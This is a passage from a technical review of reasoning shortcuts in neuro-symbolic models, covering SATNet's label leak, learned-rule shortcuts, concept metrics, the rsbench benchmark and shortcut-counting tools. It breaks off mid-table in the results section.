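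Later systems leave the parsing to a language model. In LEFT (Hsu and colleagues, 2023), the language model writes each program in a logical language, and training adjusts only the modules that ground the concepts. NeSyCoCo (Kamali and colleagues, 2025) also does this, and uses word embeddings to connect unfamiliar words to the modules for similar ones. A good parser removes most of the difficulty of learning programs, but the grounding of the concepts still depends on the answers. These systems therefore return to the problem of learning concepts under given rules, except that the rules change with each question.

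### SATNet and the leaked digit labels

SATNet, which Po-Wei Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns logical constraints. It is based on the maximum satisfiability problem, where the task is to find truth values that satisfy as many clauses (such as "A or not B") as possible. SATNet learns a matrix that records whether each variable occurs in each clause and whether the clause negates it. To do this, it replaces the search over true and false with a continuous problem whose solution has gradients. These gradients can also train a neural network that supplies the inputs.

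The main demonstration was Sudoku. A grid has 81 cells with nine possible digits each, which makes 729 yes-or-no variables. After training on 9,000 puzzles and their solutions, SATNet solved 98.3% of new puzzles without being given the rules. In a visual version, the numbers in the grid were replaced by images of handwritten digits, which a convolutional network had to read. Po-Wei Wang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 63.2% and put the theoretical maximum at 74.8%. This maximum is the probability that a classifier with 99.2% accuracy on single digits reads every given digit in a puzzle correctly. With an average of 36.2 given digits, that is 0.992³⁶·² ≈ 0.748.

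Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the visual result depended on leaked labels. The training loss compared all 729 outputs with the solution, including those for cells already filled in. This makes no difference when the input is numbers, because SATNet passes the given digits through unchanged and the loss on them is zero. In the visual version, the convolutional network predicts those digits from images, so the loss compared each prediction with the correct digit. This is ordinary supervised classification with about 36 labelled images per puzzle.

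When Chang and colleagues excluded the given cells from the loss, accuracy on visual Sudoku fell to 0%, while accuracy on the numerical version stayed at 97.6%. With the original loss, which leaked the labels of the given cells, eight of ten runs still failed completely, and the average test accuracy was 11.9%. In the two successful runs, the convolutional network first learned to classify digits from the leaked labels, and SATNet began to solve puzzles only afterward.

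This failure doesn't fit the definition of a reasoning shortcut, although Marconato and colleagues cite it as an early example. The corrected SATNet model solved none of its *training* puzzles either, whereas a model with a shortcut would have solved them using wrong digits.

Chang and colleagues then devised a much easier test. A network assigns an image of one digit to one of ten symbols, and SATNet has to map the symbols to ten outputs. Any of the 10! = 3,628,800 one-to-one assignments will do, because SATNet can learn to undo it. Even so, when both parts had a learning rate of 0.001, nine of ten runs did no better than chance. Average accuracy rose to 96.3% when the network's learning rate was a hundred times lower than SATNet's, and further changes to the optimiser and the output layer brought it to 99.1%.

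Later work solved visual Sudoku without the leak. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) added a self-supervised stage that groups the digit images before SATNet learns the puzzle, although a developer has to know the number of groups in advance. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports that its model solved 93.5% of the boards in SATNet's visual dataset. The supposed maximum of 74.8% assumed that the model reads each digit in isolation, but a model can do better by using the rest of the puzzle to interpret an unclear digit. However, a transformer stores what it learns about Sudoku in its weights, so users have no clauses to inspect.

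### Deep Symbolic Learning

*Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that stores its rules in a table. For addition, the table has one cell for each pair of symbols, and each cell holds a confidence for every possible sum. A neural network gives each image a confidence for every symbol. The model normally chooses the symbol with the highest confidence, but during training it sometimes chooses one at random to explore. The symbols chosen for the two images determine the cell, and the model outputs the sum with the highest confidence there.

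These choices have no gradient, so training adjusts the confidences behind them. The confidence of a prediction is the lowest of the confidences that led to it, as in Gödel logic. Suppose the model reads two images as symbols A and B, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and the cell for A and B contains the sum 8 with a confidence of 0.7. The model then predicts 8 with a confidence of 0.6. Training raises the confidence in B if 8 is correct and lowers it if 8 is wrong, possibly until the model reads the second image as a different symbol.

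This works well on MNIST-Add. Bortolotti and colleagues measured average F1 scores (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.98 for the concepts and 1.00 for the learned table. Daniele and colleagues also apply the same table repeatedly to sequences, such as the columns of a long sum, and report that a model trained on short sequences generalises to sequences of any length. MetaAbd (Dai and Muggleton, 2021), a related method based on abductive learning, searches for rules and concept labels together, but Daniele and colleagues note that it starts from more complex logical building blocks.

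Deep Symbolic Learning needs only an upper limit on the number of symbols and learns to ignore the ones it doesn't need. Daniele and colleagues present this as an advantage, but whether it is one depends on the label. When Bortolotti and colleagues trained the model on whether the sum was odd instead of on the sum itself, it used two of its ten symbols, because two are enough to predict the label. A 2025 variant that uses probabilistic logic instead of Gödel logic also used two.

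### Joint reasoning shortcuts

If the rules are learned, an extractor can rename the concepts without making the model wrong, so the definition of a shortcut has to allow for this. Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the *intended semantics* if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β\*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

Here P may reorder the concepts, ψ renames the values of each concept separately and one-to-one, and β\* is the correct rule. The learned rules must undo both changes before applying β\*. The bottleneck model with the reversed red light meets this condition.

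A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that reaches the maximum likelihood on the training data without the intended semantics, because its concepts, its rules, or both are wrong. The identifiability theorem from the previous section also applies here. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the intended semantics.

Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which the label is 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even. The training set contains every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The extractor could output only a parity bit for each digit, 1 for odd and 0 for even, and the learned rule could subtract the second bit from the first.

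| Pair | Example | Correct label | First bit − second bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| odd, odd | 3 and 5 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| odd, even | 7 and 2 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| even, odd (not in training) | 2 and 7 | 1 | 0 − 1 = **−1** |

The model labels the whole training set correctly, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it outputs −1, which isn't a possible label. Both parts of the model are too simple. The extractor has merged ten digits into two values, and the rule works only for the pairs in the training set.

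With a fixed rule, the parity bits would not have caused this error, because the model would add 0 and 1, get an odd number, and output the correct label. The learned rule can fail because a table for two bits has four cells and the training data determine only three of them. Subtraction is one way to fill the fourth cell, and no other way fits the labels better.

### How many joint shortcuts there are

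When the rules are learned, the counting formula from the previous section sums over every pair of an extractor and a rule, and subtracts the number of pairs with the intended semantics instead of 1. Bortolotti and colleagues calculated the number of shortcuts for smaller versions of the parity task, with all pairs of digits in training and a per-object extractor. For N = 4, they found 63 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 111,000 with a learned one. They describe the digits as ranging from 0 to N, but their figures fit N digit values, which for N = 4 are 0 to 3.

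Both numbers can be worked out by hand. Under the fixed rule, the extractor must either preserve every digit's parity or flip it for every digit. In both cases, each of the four digits has two possible readings, which gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 mappings. The published figures also appear to include mappings that swap the two images, which doubles the total to 64. One of these is correct, so the other 63 are shortcuts.

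When the rule is learned, the extractor only has to avoid giving an even digit and an odd digit the same name. The rule is a table with 16 cells, one for each pair of names, and any cell the extractor never uses can contain either label.

| Names used | Extractors | Unused cells | Pairs of extractor and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 × 2¹² = 49,152 |
| 3 | 48 | 7 | 48 × 2⁷ = 6,144 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 24 |

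The total is 55,320. Doubling it again for the order of the images and subtracting the 48 pairs with the intended semantics leaves 110,592.

Nearly nine tenths of these shortcuts come from extractors that use only two names, because each of these extractors is counted with 4,096 rules that differ only in cells it never uses. Bortolotti and colleagues estimated that about 127 shortcuts remain without such duplicates (the calculation above gives 120). With eight digit values, there are about 262,000 shortcuts under the fixed rule. Learning the rule raises the count to 5 × 10²⁰, but only about 4.2 million remain without duplicates, roughly 16 times as many as under the fixed rule. The contents of unused cells can still matter later, for example if a user corrects a concept by hand and the correction leads to a cell that training never filled.

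### Correct concepts with wrong rules

Concept labels supervise only the extractor, not the inference layer. Bortolotti and colleagues tested them as a remedy using a bottleneck model on the parity task, again without even-odd pairs in training. In some runs they trained the extractor on the correct digits, and in some they trained the inference layer directly on true digits and their correct labels, which the table calls rule supervision. All values are F1 scores averaged over five runs.

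| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Labels, pairs as in training | Rules, pairs as in training | Labels, even-odd pairs | Rules, even-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| none | full | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| full | none | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| full | full | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

With full concept labels and no rule supervision, the model scored 0.97 on familiar pairs but only 0.40 on even-odd pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues give no concept score for this experiment, but the extractor had a correct label for every digit and processed each image separately, so it presumably read digits about equally well in both kinds of pair. The low score came from the rules the model learned. Of the 100 digit pairs, 25 have an even digit followed by an odd one. Perfect concepts lead the model to the right cell for these pairs, but no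 training example shows what the cell should contain.

The same can happen whenever two concepts always occur together in training. If every pedestrian in the training images were on a zebra crossing and every crossing had a pedestrian on it, a learned rule could stop the car for crossings instead of pedestrians. Even if the extractor identified both perfectly, the car would then not stop for a pedestrian anywhere else on the road.

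Rule supervision without concept labels didn't help with even-odd pairs. This is surprising, since a layer that had learned the correct rule would give the same answer in either order. Any per-object extractor that was certain of its concepts and fitted the odd-even pairs would then get the even-odd pairs right too. The layer probably didn't follow the rule on the outputs that the extractor produced. Only combining rule supervision with concept labels gave good labels on these new pairs. Even then, the rules scored only 0.69 on them, with a standard deviation of 0.27. This is hard to reconcile with a label score of 0.97, because accurate labels from accurate concepts seem to require accurate rules.

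### When renaming the concepts is legitimate

If a model learns concepts without concept labels, the developer has to work out after training what each symbol means. The developer usually runs the model on some annotated images and compares its symbols with the true concepts. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the best overall agreement. The developer renames the concepts accordingly and makes the same change in the rules.

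One of Bortolotti and colleagues' bottleneck models shows how this works on MNIST-Add. Before renaming, its learned table gave 0 + 0 = 8 and 0 + 1 = 7. But the table was consistent, and it corresponds to the following names.

| Symbol in the model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit it stands for | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

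Replacing the symbols with digits turns the table into ordinary addition. In this task, a developer who knows that the rule is addition could work out which digit each symbol stands for without annotated images, because two copies of a symbol add up to twice its digit. Renaming is legitimate here because the names form a permutation, with each symbol standing for exactly one digit, so the change loses no information and the model makes the same predictions as before.

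Renaming can also repair some shortcuts under fixed rules. If an extractor has swapped red lights and pedestrians, swapping the two names back corrects the concepts, and the ambulance from the first section would then stop for pedestrians. Renaming can't repair the merged extractor, because its output lacks the information to tell the two hazards apart.

In the parity task, Deep Symbolic Learning collapses ten digits into two symbols, so a developer who renames them by one-to-one matching can give each symbol only one digit, for instance 4 for the even symbol and 7 for the odd one. If all digits are equally common, the model then identifies 4s and 7s correctly and gets the other eight digits wrong, for an accuracy of 20%. The F1 score is 1/3 for each of the two matched digits and zero for the rest, which averages about 0.07. Bortolotti and colleagues report the same two values for this model.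 It would be more accurate to call the symbols "even" and "odd". These concepts are enough to predict parity, but nobody could reuse them to add two numbers.

An extractor can also keep all the information but learn concepts that can't be corrected by renaming them one at a time. Suppose a driving model learns concept A, which is true if there is a red light, and concept B, which is true if there is a red light or a pedestrian but not both. The rule "stop if A or B" gives the correct action in all four kinds of scene, and each kind has its own combination of A and B. But B matches neither "pedestrian" nor "no pedestrian", so renaming B alone would not make it correct. A developer would have to translate each combination of A and B instead, which takes four entries. The full BDD-OIA task has 21 concepts, so the same approach would take over two million entries, and the task has fewer than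 16,000 training images.

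## How are concept accuracy and shortcuts measured?

Researchers usually measure concept quality by comparing a model's concepts with annotations withheld during training. They can also test the model on data where wrong concepts lead to wrong labels, count the shortcuts a task allows, or train several models and see whether their concepts agree.

Label accuracy on an ordinary test set can't replace these measures, because a shortcut gives the correct label for every combination of concepts in the training set, and the test set contains the same combinations.

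### Concept accuracy, F1 and the confusion matrix

Concept accuracy is the share of concepts that the extractor predicts correctly. It is misleading when a concept is rare. In BDD-OIA, for example, only 163 of almost 23,000 frames have a person as an obstacle, according to the published counts. An extractor that never reported a person would still be right about this concept more than 99% of the time.

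The F1 score avoids this problem. For one concept value,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. An extractor that never reports a person has no correct detections and scores 0. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all the values, so a rare digit counts as much as a common one.

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) use macro F1 for digits and shapes. For driving, they average the separate F1 scores of the 21 yes-or-no concepts. This average can hide a dangerous mistake, since an extractor that recognised 20 concepts perfectly but never detected a person would still score 20/21, or about 0.95.

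The concept confusion matrix shows which concepts the model confuses, which a single score doesn't. It has a row for each true value and a column for each predicted value, and the cell Cᵢⱼ gives the share of cases with true value i that the model predicts as j. The matrix in effect estimates the concept remapping from test data. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. Swapping two values produces two large entries off the diagonal, and merging values leaves some columns empty.

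Ordinary neural networks have no concept layer to compare with annotations, so Bortolotti and colleagues use TCAV, which trains a linear classifier on the network's internal activations to separate images with a concept from images without it. The classifier's weights define a direction, and the concept counts as present if a small step in that direction would raise the network's output. A network may represent a concept in a form that no linear classifier can find, so a low score doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

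### Concept collapse

Concept collapse measures how far an extractor merges different concepts into fewer ones. Bortolotti and colleagues define it as

Cls = 1 − p/m,

where m is the number of columns in the confusion matrix and p is the number of columns with at least one entry above zero. A digit reader that uses only four of the ten digits has a collapse of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The merged driving extractor uses two of the four combinations, "nothing" and "red light", so its collapse is 0.5.

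A digit reader that permutes the ten digits, so that each gets another digit's name, has a collapse of 1 − 10/10 = 0, even though its concept accuracy is also 0. Marconato and colleagues point out in the 2026 overview that collapse can't reveal such shortcuts. Low collapse is therefore a good sign only when concept accuracy is high.

The measure is also sensitive to noise, because it counts any entry above zero. Suppose the reader that uses four digits made six stray predictions in 10,000 images, one for each unused digit. Its collapse would fall from 0.6 to 0, although it would still merge the digits in almost every image.

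Collapse is harder to interpret when there are many concepts. For example, 21 yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations, most of which never occur in the test set. In that case, Bortolotti and colleagues set m to the number of distinct combinations that occur among either the true or the predicted concepts. If a test set had ten combinations and an extractor turned them into ten entirely different ones, m would be 20 and p would be 10, so the collapse would be 0.5 even though the extractor had merged nothing. High collapse on a driving task is therefore weaker evidence of merging than the same value on a digit task.

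### Calibration error

Calibration error measures whether a model's confidence in its concepts matches how often they are right. The usual version sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total.

Suppose an extractor reports a red light with 0.98 confidence in each of 100 frames, of which 50 show a red light and 50 show only a pedestrian. Its accuracy is 0.5, so its calibration error is 0.48. If it reported a confidence of 0.5 for the same frames, the error would be 0.

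*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model should be uncertain about the concepts that shortcuts affect and confident about the rest. It found that existing models tend to choose one combination of concepts, often a wrong one, with high confidence. Calibration error captures this overconfidence, but it doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes concepts. For example, if all ten digits are equally common, a model that gives each digit a probability of 0.1 for every image is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't tell the digits apart.

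### Accuracy on out-of-distribution data

Label accuracy can help reveal reasoning shortcuts when a model is tested on combinations of concepts left out of training, or on the same concepts with a different rule, as in the ambulance example. Both tests require correct labels for the new data, but no concept annotations.

Some shortcuts go undetected when a model is tested on combinations missing from training. For example, an extractor that flips both bits still gets their XOR right. Testing the same extractor with a new rule, such as AND, can expose the flip. The extractor would read two images of 0 as two 1s, and the model would wrongly answer "true".

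The result also depends on how often the test data trigger the mistake. In an emergency, the ambulance with the merged extractor makes a mistake exactly when there is a pedestrian on the road. If pedestrians appeared in 5% of the emergency scenes, its accuracy on those scenes would be 95%. A high score therefore rules out only the shortcuts that the test would have exposed. A low score doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut, since unfamiliar-looking images can also reduce accuracy. Using test images in the same style as the training images makes that explanation less likely.

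### The tasks in rsbench

The main public collection of such tests is rsbench, which Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024. Earlier datasets with concept annotations, such as the bird collection CUB200, had no rules, and earlier suites for learning and reasoning lacked suitable out-of-distribution data. rsbench combines eight tasks with code for the metrics and a tool for counting shortcuts. Most tasks have a generator that lets users specify the rule and the combinations of concepts that may occur in training.

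| Task | Input | Concepts | Label | Training / test / out-of-distribution examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | two digit images | two digits from 0 to 4 | their sum | 2,940 / 420 / 1,080 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | two digit images | two digits from 0 to 9 | their sum | 6,720 / 960 / 5,040 |
| MNMath | several digit images | one digit per image | results of a system of equations | set by user |
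| MNLogic | several images of 0s and 1s | one bit per image | whether a logical formula is true | set by user |
| Kand-Logic | three pictures with three figures each | shape and colour of each figure | whether the pictures share a pattern | 4,000 / 1,000 / none supplied |
| CLE4EVR | rendered 3D scene | shape, colour, size and material of each object | whether two objects have the same shape and colour | set by user |
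| BDD-OIA | real dashcam frame | 21 yes-or-no concepts | which of four actions are allowed | 16,082 / 4,572 / none |
| SDD-OIA | rendered traffic scene | the same 21 concepts | which of four actions are allowed | 6,820 / 1,464 / 1,000 |

The arithmetic datasets MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd restrict which digits occur together, so that even a per-object extractor can learn a shortcut. For example, one MNIST-Half shortcut maps 2 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3, which gives a sum of 5 instead of 7 for a new pair of 3 and 4.

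Training in MNIST-EvenOdd never pairs an even digit with an odd one, so testing on such pairs can expose shortcuts, though not every pair does. The one-to-one shortcut described earlier adds 5 to digits from 0 to 4 and subtracts 5 from digits from 5 to 9, so the sum stays correct whenever a pair has one digit from each range. This is true of 13 of the 25 combinations of an even and an odd digit. If all 25 were equally common, a model using this shortcut would misread every digit but still get 52% of the sums right.

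A network that processes both images together has even more freedom. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* gives the example of a network that reads every pair that sums to 10 as an 8 and a 2.

MNMath generalises addition to systems of equations. If 3 and 4 occur in training only as 3 + 4 = 7, the extractor can swap them. Adding 2 and 4 would then give 5 instead of 6. Users can vary the number of equations, the digits and the operations, and hold back chosen combinations for testing.

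MNLogic does the same for logical formulas. By default, it uses the XOR of several bits, but it can also generate random formulas. Flipping the bits, as in the XOR example above, is a typical shortcut, and testing with a different formula can expose it.

In the default version of Kand-Logic, the label is positive if the pictures match in colour or shape. For instance, all the figures in each picture might have the same colour, or exactly two figures in each might have the same shape. Because the rule treats the two properties alike, an extractor could report shapes as colours and colours as shapes without changing any label. The default data include no out-of-distribution split, but a user could generate one with a rule that refers only to colour. A model using this extractor would then compare shapes and give wrong answers.

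The matching task from the first section comes from CLE4EVR. A scene is positive if at least two of its objects have both the same shape and the same colour. If pink rings and grey spheres never appear together in training, the extractor can learn to treat them as the same. The model would then classify a test scene with one of each and no matching objects as positive, when it should be negative. The objects can also hide one another, which makes the concepts harder to recognise.

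BDD-OIA is a driving dataset of real images with hand-annotated concepts. Its rules allow the car to move forward if the light is green, the car can follow the traffic or the road is clear, and require it to stop for a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle. Similar rules cover left and right turns. Researchers can calculate concept accuracy from the annotations, but the dataset has no out-of-distribution split.

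Bortolotti and colleagues created SDD-OIA to fill this gap. Its generator chooses the actions, then concepts that lead to them, then objects that fit the concepts, and then renders the scene. This guarantees that every concept is visible from the car and that the actions follow from the concepts. The out-of-distribution test uses the ambulance rule, which exposes extractors that confuse pedestrians with red lights. This control makes the scenes less realistic, so success on rendered crossroads may not carry over to real streets.

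In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues planned to add more tasks, including visual Sudoku, Raven's matrices (a visual intelligence test) and ROAD-R, a driving dataset with logical requirements. Later researchers still use the original tasks. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested their method on MNIST-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic and BDD-OIA. Others have built tasks for more specific questions, such as Gao and Jiang's bird and cat counts from 2026 and the 2025 parity task for models that learn their rules.

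### Counting shortcuts before training

A developer can also examine the task itself before training any model. The tool countrss, which is part of rsbench, calculates the shortcut count from the earlier section on when labels and rules determine the concepts. Listing the remappings one by one quickly becomes impossible, since three bits already have 8⁸, or almost 17 million. The tool instead translates the problem into a logical formula and counts its solutions:

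1. It represents a remapping as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each true concept value and a column for each learned one. For the simplified driving rule, the rows are "red light", "no red light", "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and the columns are the same.
2. It requires every true value to lead to exactly one learned value.
3. For every combination of concepts in the training data, it requires the learned concepts to give the correct label.
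4. A program called a model counter calculates how many grids meet all the conditions.

The grid that swaps red lights and pedestrians is a solution. A grid that keeps "red light" but always reports "no pedestrian" isn't, because a frame with only a pedestrian would get the label "go".

Exact counting is feasible only for small tasks. For larger ones, countrss uses ApproxMC, an approximate counter that returns a number within a chosen margin of the true count with a chosen probability. This margin matters little when the count is in the millions, but a developer who wants to know whether the count is exactly 1 needs a different method.

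Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two formulas with three bits. Their counts include the correct remapping, so a task without shortcuts has a count of 1.

| Training data | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example | 48 if its label is 1, 336 if its label is 0 | 192 |

These numbers can be worked out by hand from the tool's main assumption, that each learned bit depends on exactly one true bit. There are six ways to pair learned bits with true bits, and each learned bit can copy its true bit, flip it, or always be 0 or 1. That gives 6 × 4³ = 384 possible remappings. A single XOR example rules out half of them, leaving 192. With all eight combinations, XOR allows any of the six pairings and the four ways to flip an even number of bits, which leaves 24. AND allows no flips, so only six remappings remain, the correct one and five that only reorder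 the bits.

Marconato and colleagues explain that countrss assumes a per-object extractor because the formula would otherwise have far too many variables for current solvers. An unrestricted extractor has 7⁷ = 823,543 remappings that fit AND, but countrss counts only 6. For the simplified driving rule without the green light, the same restriction leaves only the correct extractor and the swapped one, and excludes the merged extractor, whose "red light" depends on two true concepts. A low count would therefore be weak evidence that a network that looks at the whole dashcam frame has few shortcuts.

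The tool also needs each input to determine its concepts and each combination of concepts to determine its label. Bortolotti and colleagues say that every task in the suite except BDD-OIA meets these conditions. They give no run times and list larger tasks as future work. The number of combinations can also become a problem. Kand-Logic has 18 concepts with three values each, which gives 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, combinations.

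### Certifying that no shortcut exists

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino present a procedure that looks for shortcuts directly. It applies answer set programming, the form of logic programming used in NeurASP, to the task before training. The developer lists the kinds of input, the concept values, the constraints and the intended reading. The procedure first checks that the intended reading satisfies the constraints, then uses a solver to search for any other reading that does. If the solver finds none, the intended reading is the only one possible.

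If another reading exists, the solver returns it, so the developer learns which concepts the model could confuse, not just how many shortcuts there are. The solver can stop at the first such reading if the developer only needs to know whether one exists. Takemura and colleagues instead asked for up to 10,000 readings on versions of eight tasks, and ran each search with and without requiring readings to be one-to-one.

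| Task | Kinds of input | Shortcuts, any reading | Shortcuts, one-to-one only | Time, any reading (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.29 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 0.30 |
| MNMath | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.30 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | 0.47 |
| Kand-Logic | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 0.47 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 0.53 |
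| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 0.53 |

The searches took about half a second at most. MNIST-XOR, with two kinds of input, took longer than MNIST-EvenOdd, with ten, so much of the time was probably spent starting the solver. For the largest tasks, the times cover only finding 10,000 readings, not a full search. Proving that a large task has no shortcuts could take much longer, because the problem is coNP-complete.

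The last four rows also don't describe the full datasets. Takemura and colleagues represented each of these tasks by two to eight artificial examples, and reduced the concepts of Kand-Logic from 18 to 8. More examples can only rule out readings, so a count of zero would remain valid for the full training set, but a higher count might shrink or fall to zero. The figure of "at least 10,000" for BDD-OIA therefore shows that a few examples leave the concepts very ambiguous, but it isn't a lower bound on the number of shortcuts in the real data.

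A certificate also covers only the readings the procedure searched. The standard version considers only one-to-one readings, so it would miss both MNIST-Half shortcuts. To exclude mergers, a developer has to run the search without the one-to-one requirement. Even then, the procedure assumes that each kind of input always gets the same reading. For digits, this amounts to assuming that the network reads each image separately, so the certificate wouldn't apply to a network that reads a pair of images as a whole.

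### Comparing independently trained models

Without concept annotations, a developer can check for shortcuts by training several models on the same task and comparing the concepts they predict. Marconato and colleagues explain that if a task allows many shortcuts, separate training runs will probably find different ones. If it allows none, all models that fit the labels perfectly must predict the same concepts, under the assumptions of the identifiability theorem.

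The models' disagreement can be measured by averaging their concept probabilities and calculating the entropy of the average:

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(c | x) ln p̄(c | x), where p̄(c | x) = (1/r) Σ pⱼ(c | x).

Here r is the number of models, pⱼ is the concept distribution of model j, and the first sum runs over all combinations of concepts. Suppose two models both output "stop" for an image, but one is certain that it shows only a pedestrian and the other is certain that it shows only a red light. Each model's concept distribution has an entropy of zero, but their average gives both readings a probability of 0.5 and has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. Comparing models can therefore reveal an ambiguity that neither the labels nor a single model's confidence would show.

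Disagreement between models is useful evidence of shortcuts only if all the models fit the labels well, because half-trained networks also disagree. Even well-trained models may differ on an image that could be either a 4 or a 9. If the models learn their own rules, the developer has to match their symbols before comparing them, since the same concept can have different names in two models.

Agreement is much weaker evidence, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut. For a per-object extractor, the XOR of two bits allows only the correct solution and the flipped one. If training found each half the time, five independent runs would all agree in one case out of 16. But if a bias in the architecture or the optimiser led to the flipped solution 90% of the time, all five would agree on the wrong concepts in 59% of cases.

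Such biases are plausible because training tends to strengthen whichever concept a model already favours, and models with the same design may start with similar biases. Varying the optimiser and architecture as well as the random starting point should make the comparison stricter, since Gao and Jiang found that the choice of optimiser can change which concepts a network learns. But models with different designs can still share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that the concepts are correct.

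## How do the standard models score?

Without concept labels or other remedies, the standard models often predict labels well from concepts that are no better than guesses. The first systematic measurements, in 2023, already showed this. Some label scores differed considerably in later tests, but the concept scores hardly changed.

### The first measurements

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues asked how many of the models that fit the labels had taken a shortcut. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on the XOR of three bits and on MNIST-Add, using training data that included every combination of concepts. For each architecture, they trained models until 30 had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95, then checked the concepts those models had learned.

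On XOR, every one of these models had learned a shortcut, even though the input was the true bits rather than images of them, so the network had nothing difficult to recognise. On MNIST-Add, the share of models with a shortcut was 97% for DeepProbLog, 83% for the semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When Marconato and colleagues repeated the experiment with per-object extractors, the share fell to zero on both tasks. For MNIST-Add, this agrees with the shortcut count given earlier. For XOR, an extractor that treats all bits alike could only flip all three, which would change the label.

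A per-object extractor did not prevent reasoning shortcuts on MNIST-EvenOdd, where training never mixes even and odd digits. Over ten runs, the average label F1 was 0.85 for DeepProbLog, 0.99 for the semantic loss and 0.98 for Logic Tensor Networks, but no architecture had a concept F1 above 0.003. Random guessing among ten digits would score about 0.10, so the networks systematically misidentified the digits.

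The rules determine which shortcuts exist, but visual resemblance between digits can make one of them much more likely. This may explain which wrong reading the models learned. Marconato and colleagues note in their paper on continual learning that a network can easily confuse a handwritten 4 with a 9. Given the training sums, that mistake forces the other even digits into the one-to-one shortcut described earlier, which the models in their experiments often learned.

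The same digits can also give very different concept scores under different rules. In another experiment from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, the models were given only three kinds of digit pair and had to predict either their sum or their product. With the sum as the label, concept F1 was zero for all three architectures. With the product, it was 0.38 for DeepProbLog, 0.76 for the semantic loss and 0.78 for Logic Tensor Networks. The last two still misread one of the digits every time it appeared, although their label F1 was at least 0.98.

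### The rsbench comparison

When Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench in 2024, they compared DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks with three kinds of neural model: a concept bottleneck model, which learns its own rule on top of the concepts; a plain neural network; and a small classifier trained on features from CLIP, a large vision model pretrained to match images with captions.

Each model was trained with ten random seeds, or five on MNMath and MNLogic, for up to 40 passes through the data. The version with the best label F1 on a validation set was kept from each run. This is realistic, because a developer without concept labels would have to choose the same way, but it doesn't take concept quality into account.

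The networks differed by task:

- On the digit tasks, DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the bottleneck model used small convolutional networks.
- On Kand-Logic, these three models received the figures already cut out of the picture, one at a time, while the plain network and CLIP received whole pictures.
- On SDD-OIA, the same three used ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. The plain network started from scratch.

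The bottleneck model also had some concept labels, because without them it would amount to a plain network. It received 100 labelled examples on MNIST-EvenOdd (only for the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9), 20 on Kand-Logic (for red, squares and circles) and about 700 on SDD-OIA (for nine of the 21 concepts). It had labels for 0, 5 and 9 on MNMath and none on MNLogic.

Two of the neuro-symbolic models also had help in training, from an entropy term that encourages the extractor to use all the concept values. DeepProbLog used this remedy on MNIST-EvenOdd, and Logic Tensor Networks used it on both MNIST-EvenOdd and Kand-Logic, so the table does not show how they score on those datasets without it.

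The table gives averages over the seeds, with standard deviations for the label scores. The concept scores varied less, with standard deviations of at most 0.10. Only SDD-OIA has an out-of-distribution score, which comes from the ambulance rule.

| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Out-of-distribution label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog, entropy term | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.61 | – |
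| | Logic Tensor Network, entropy term | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | – |
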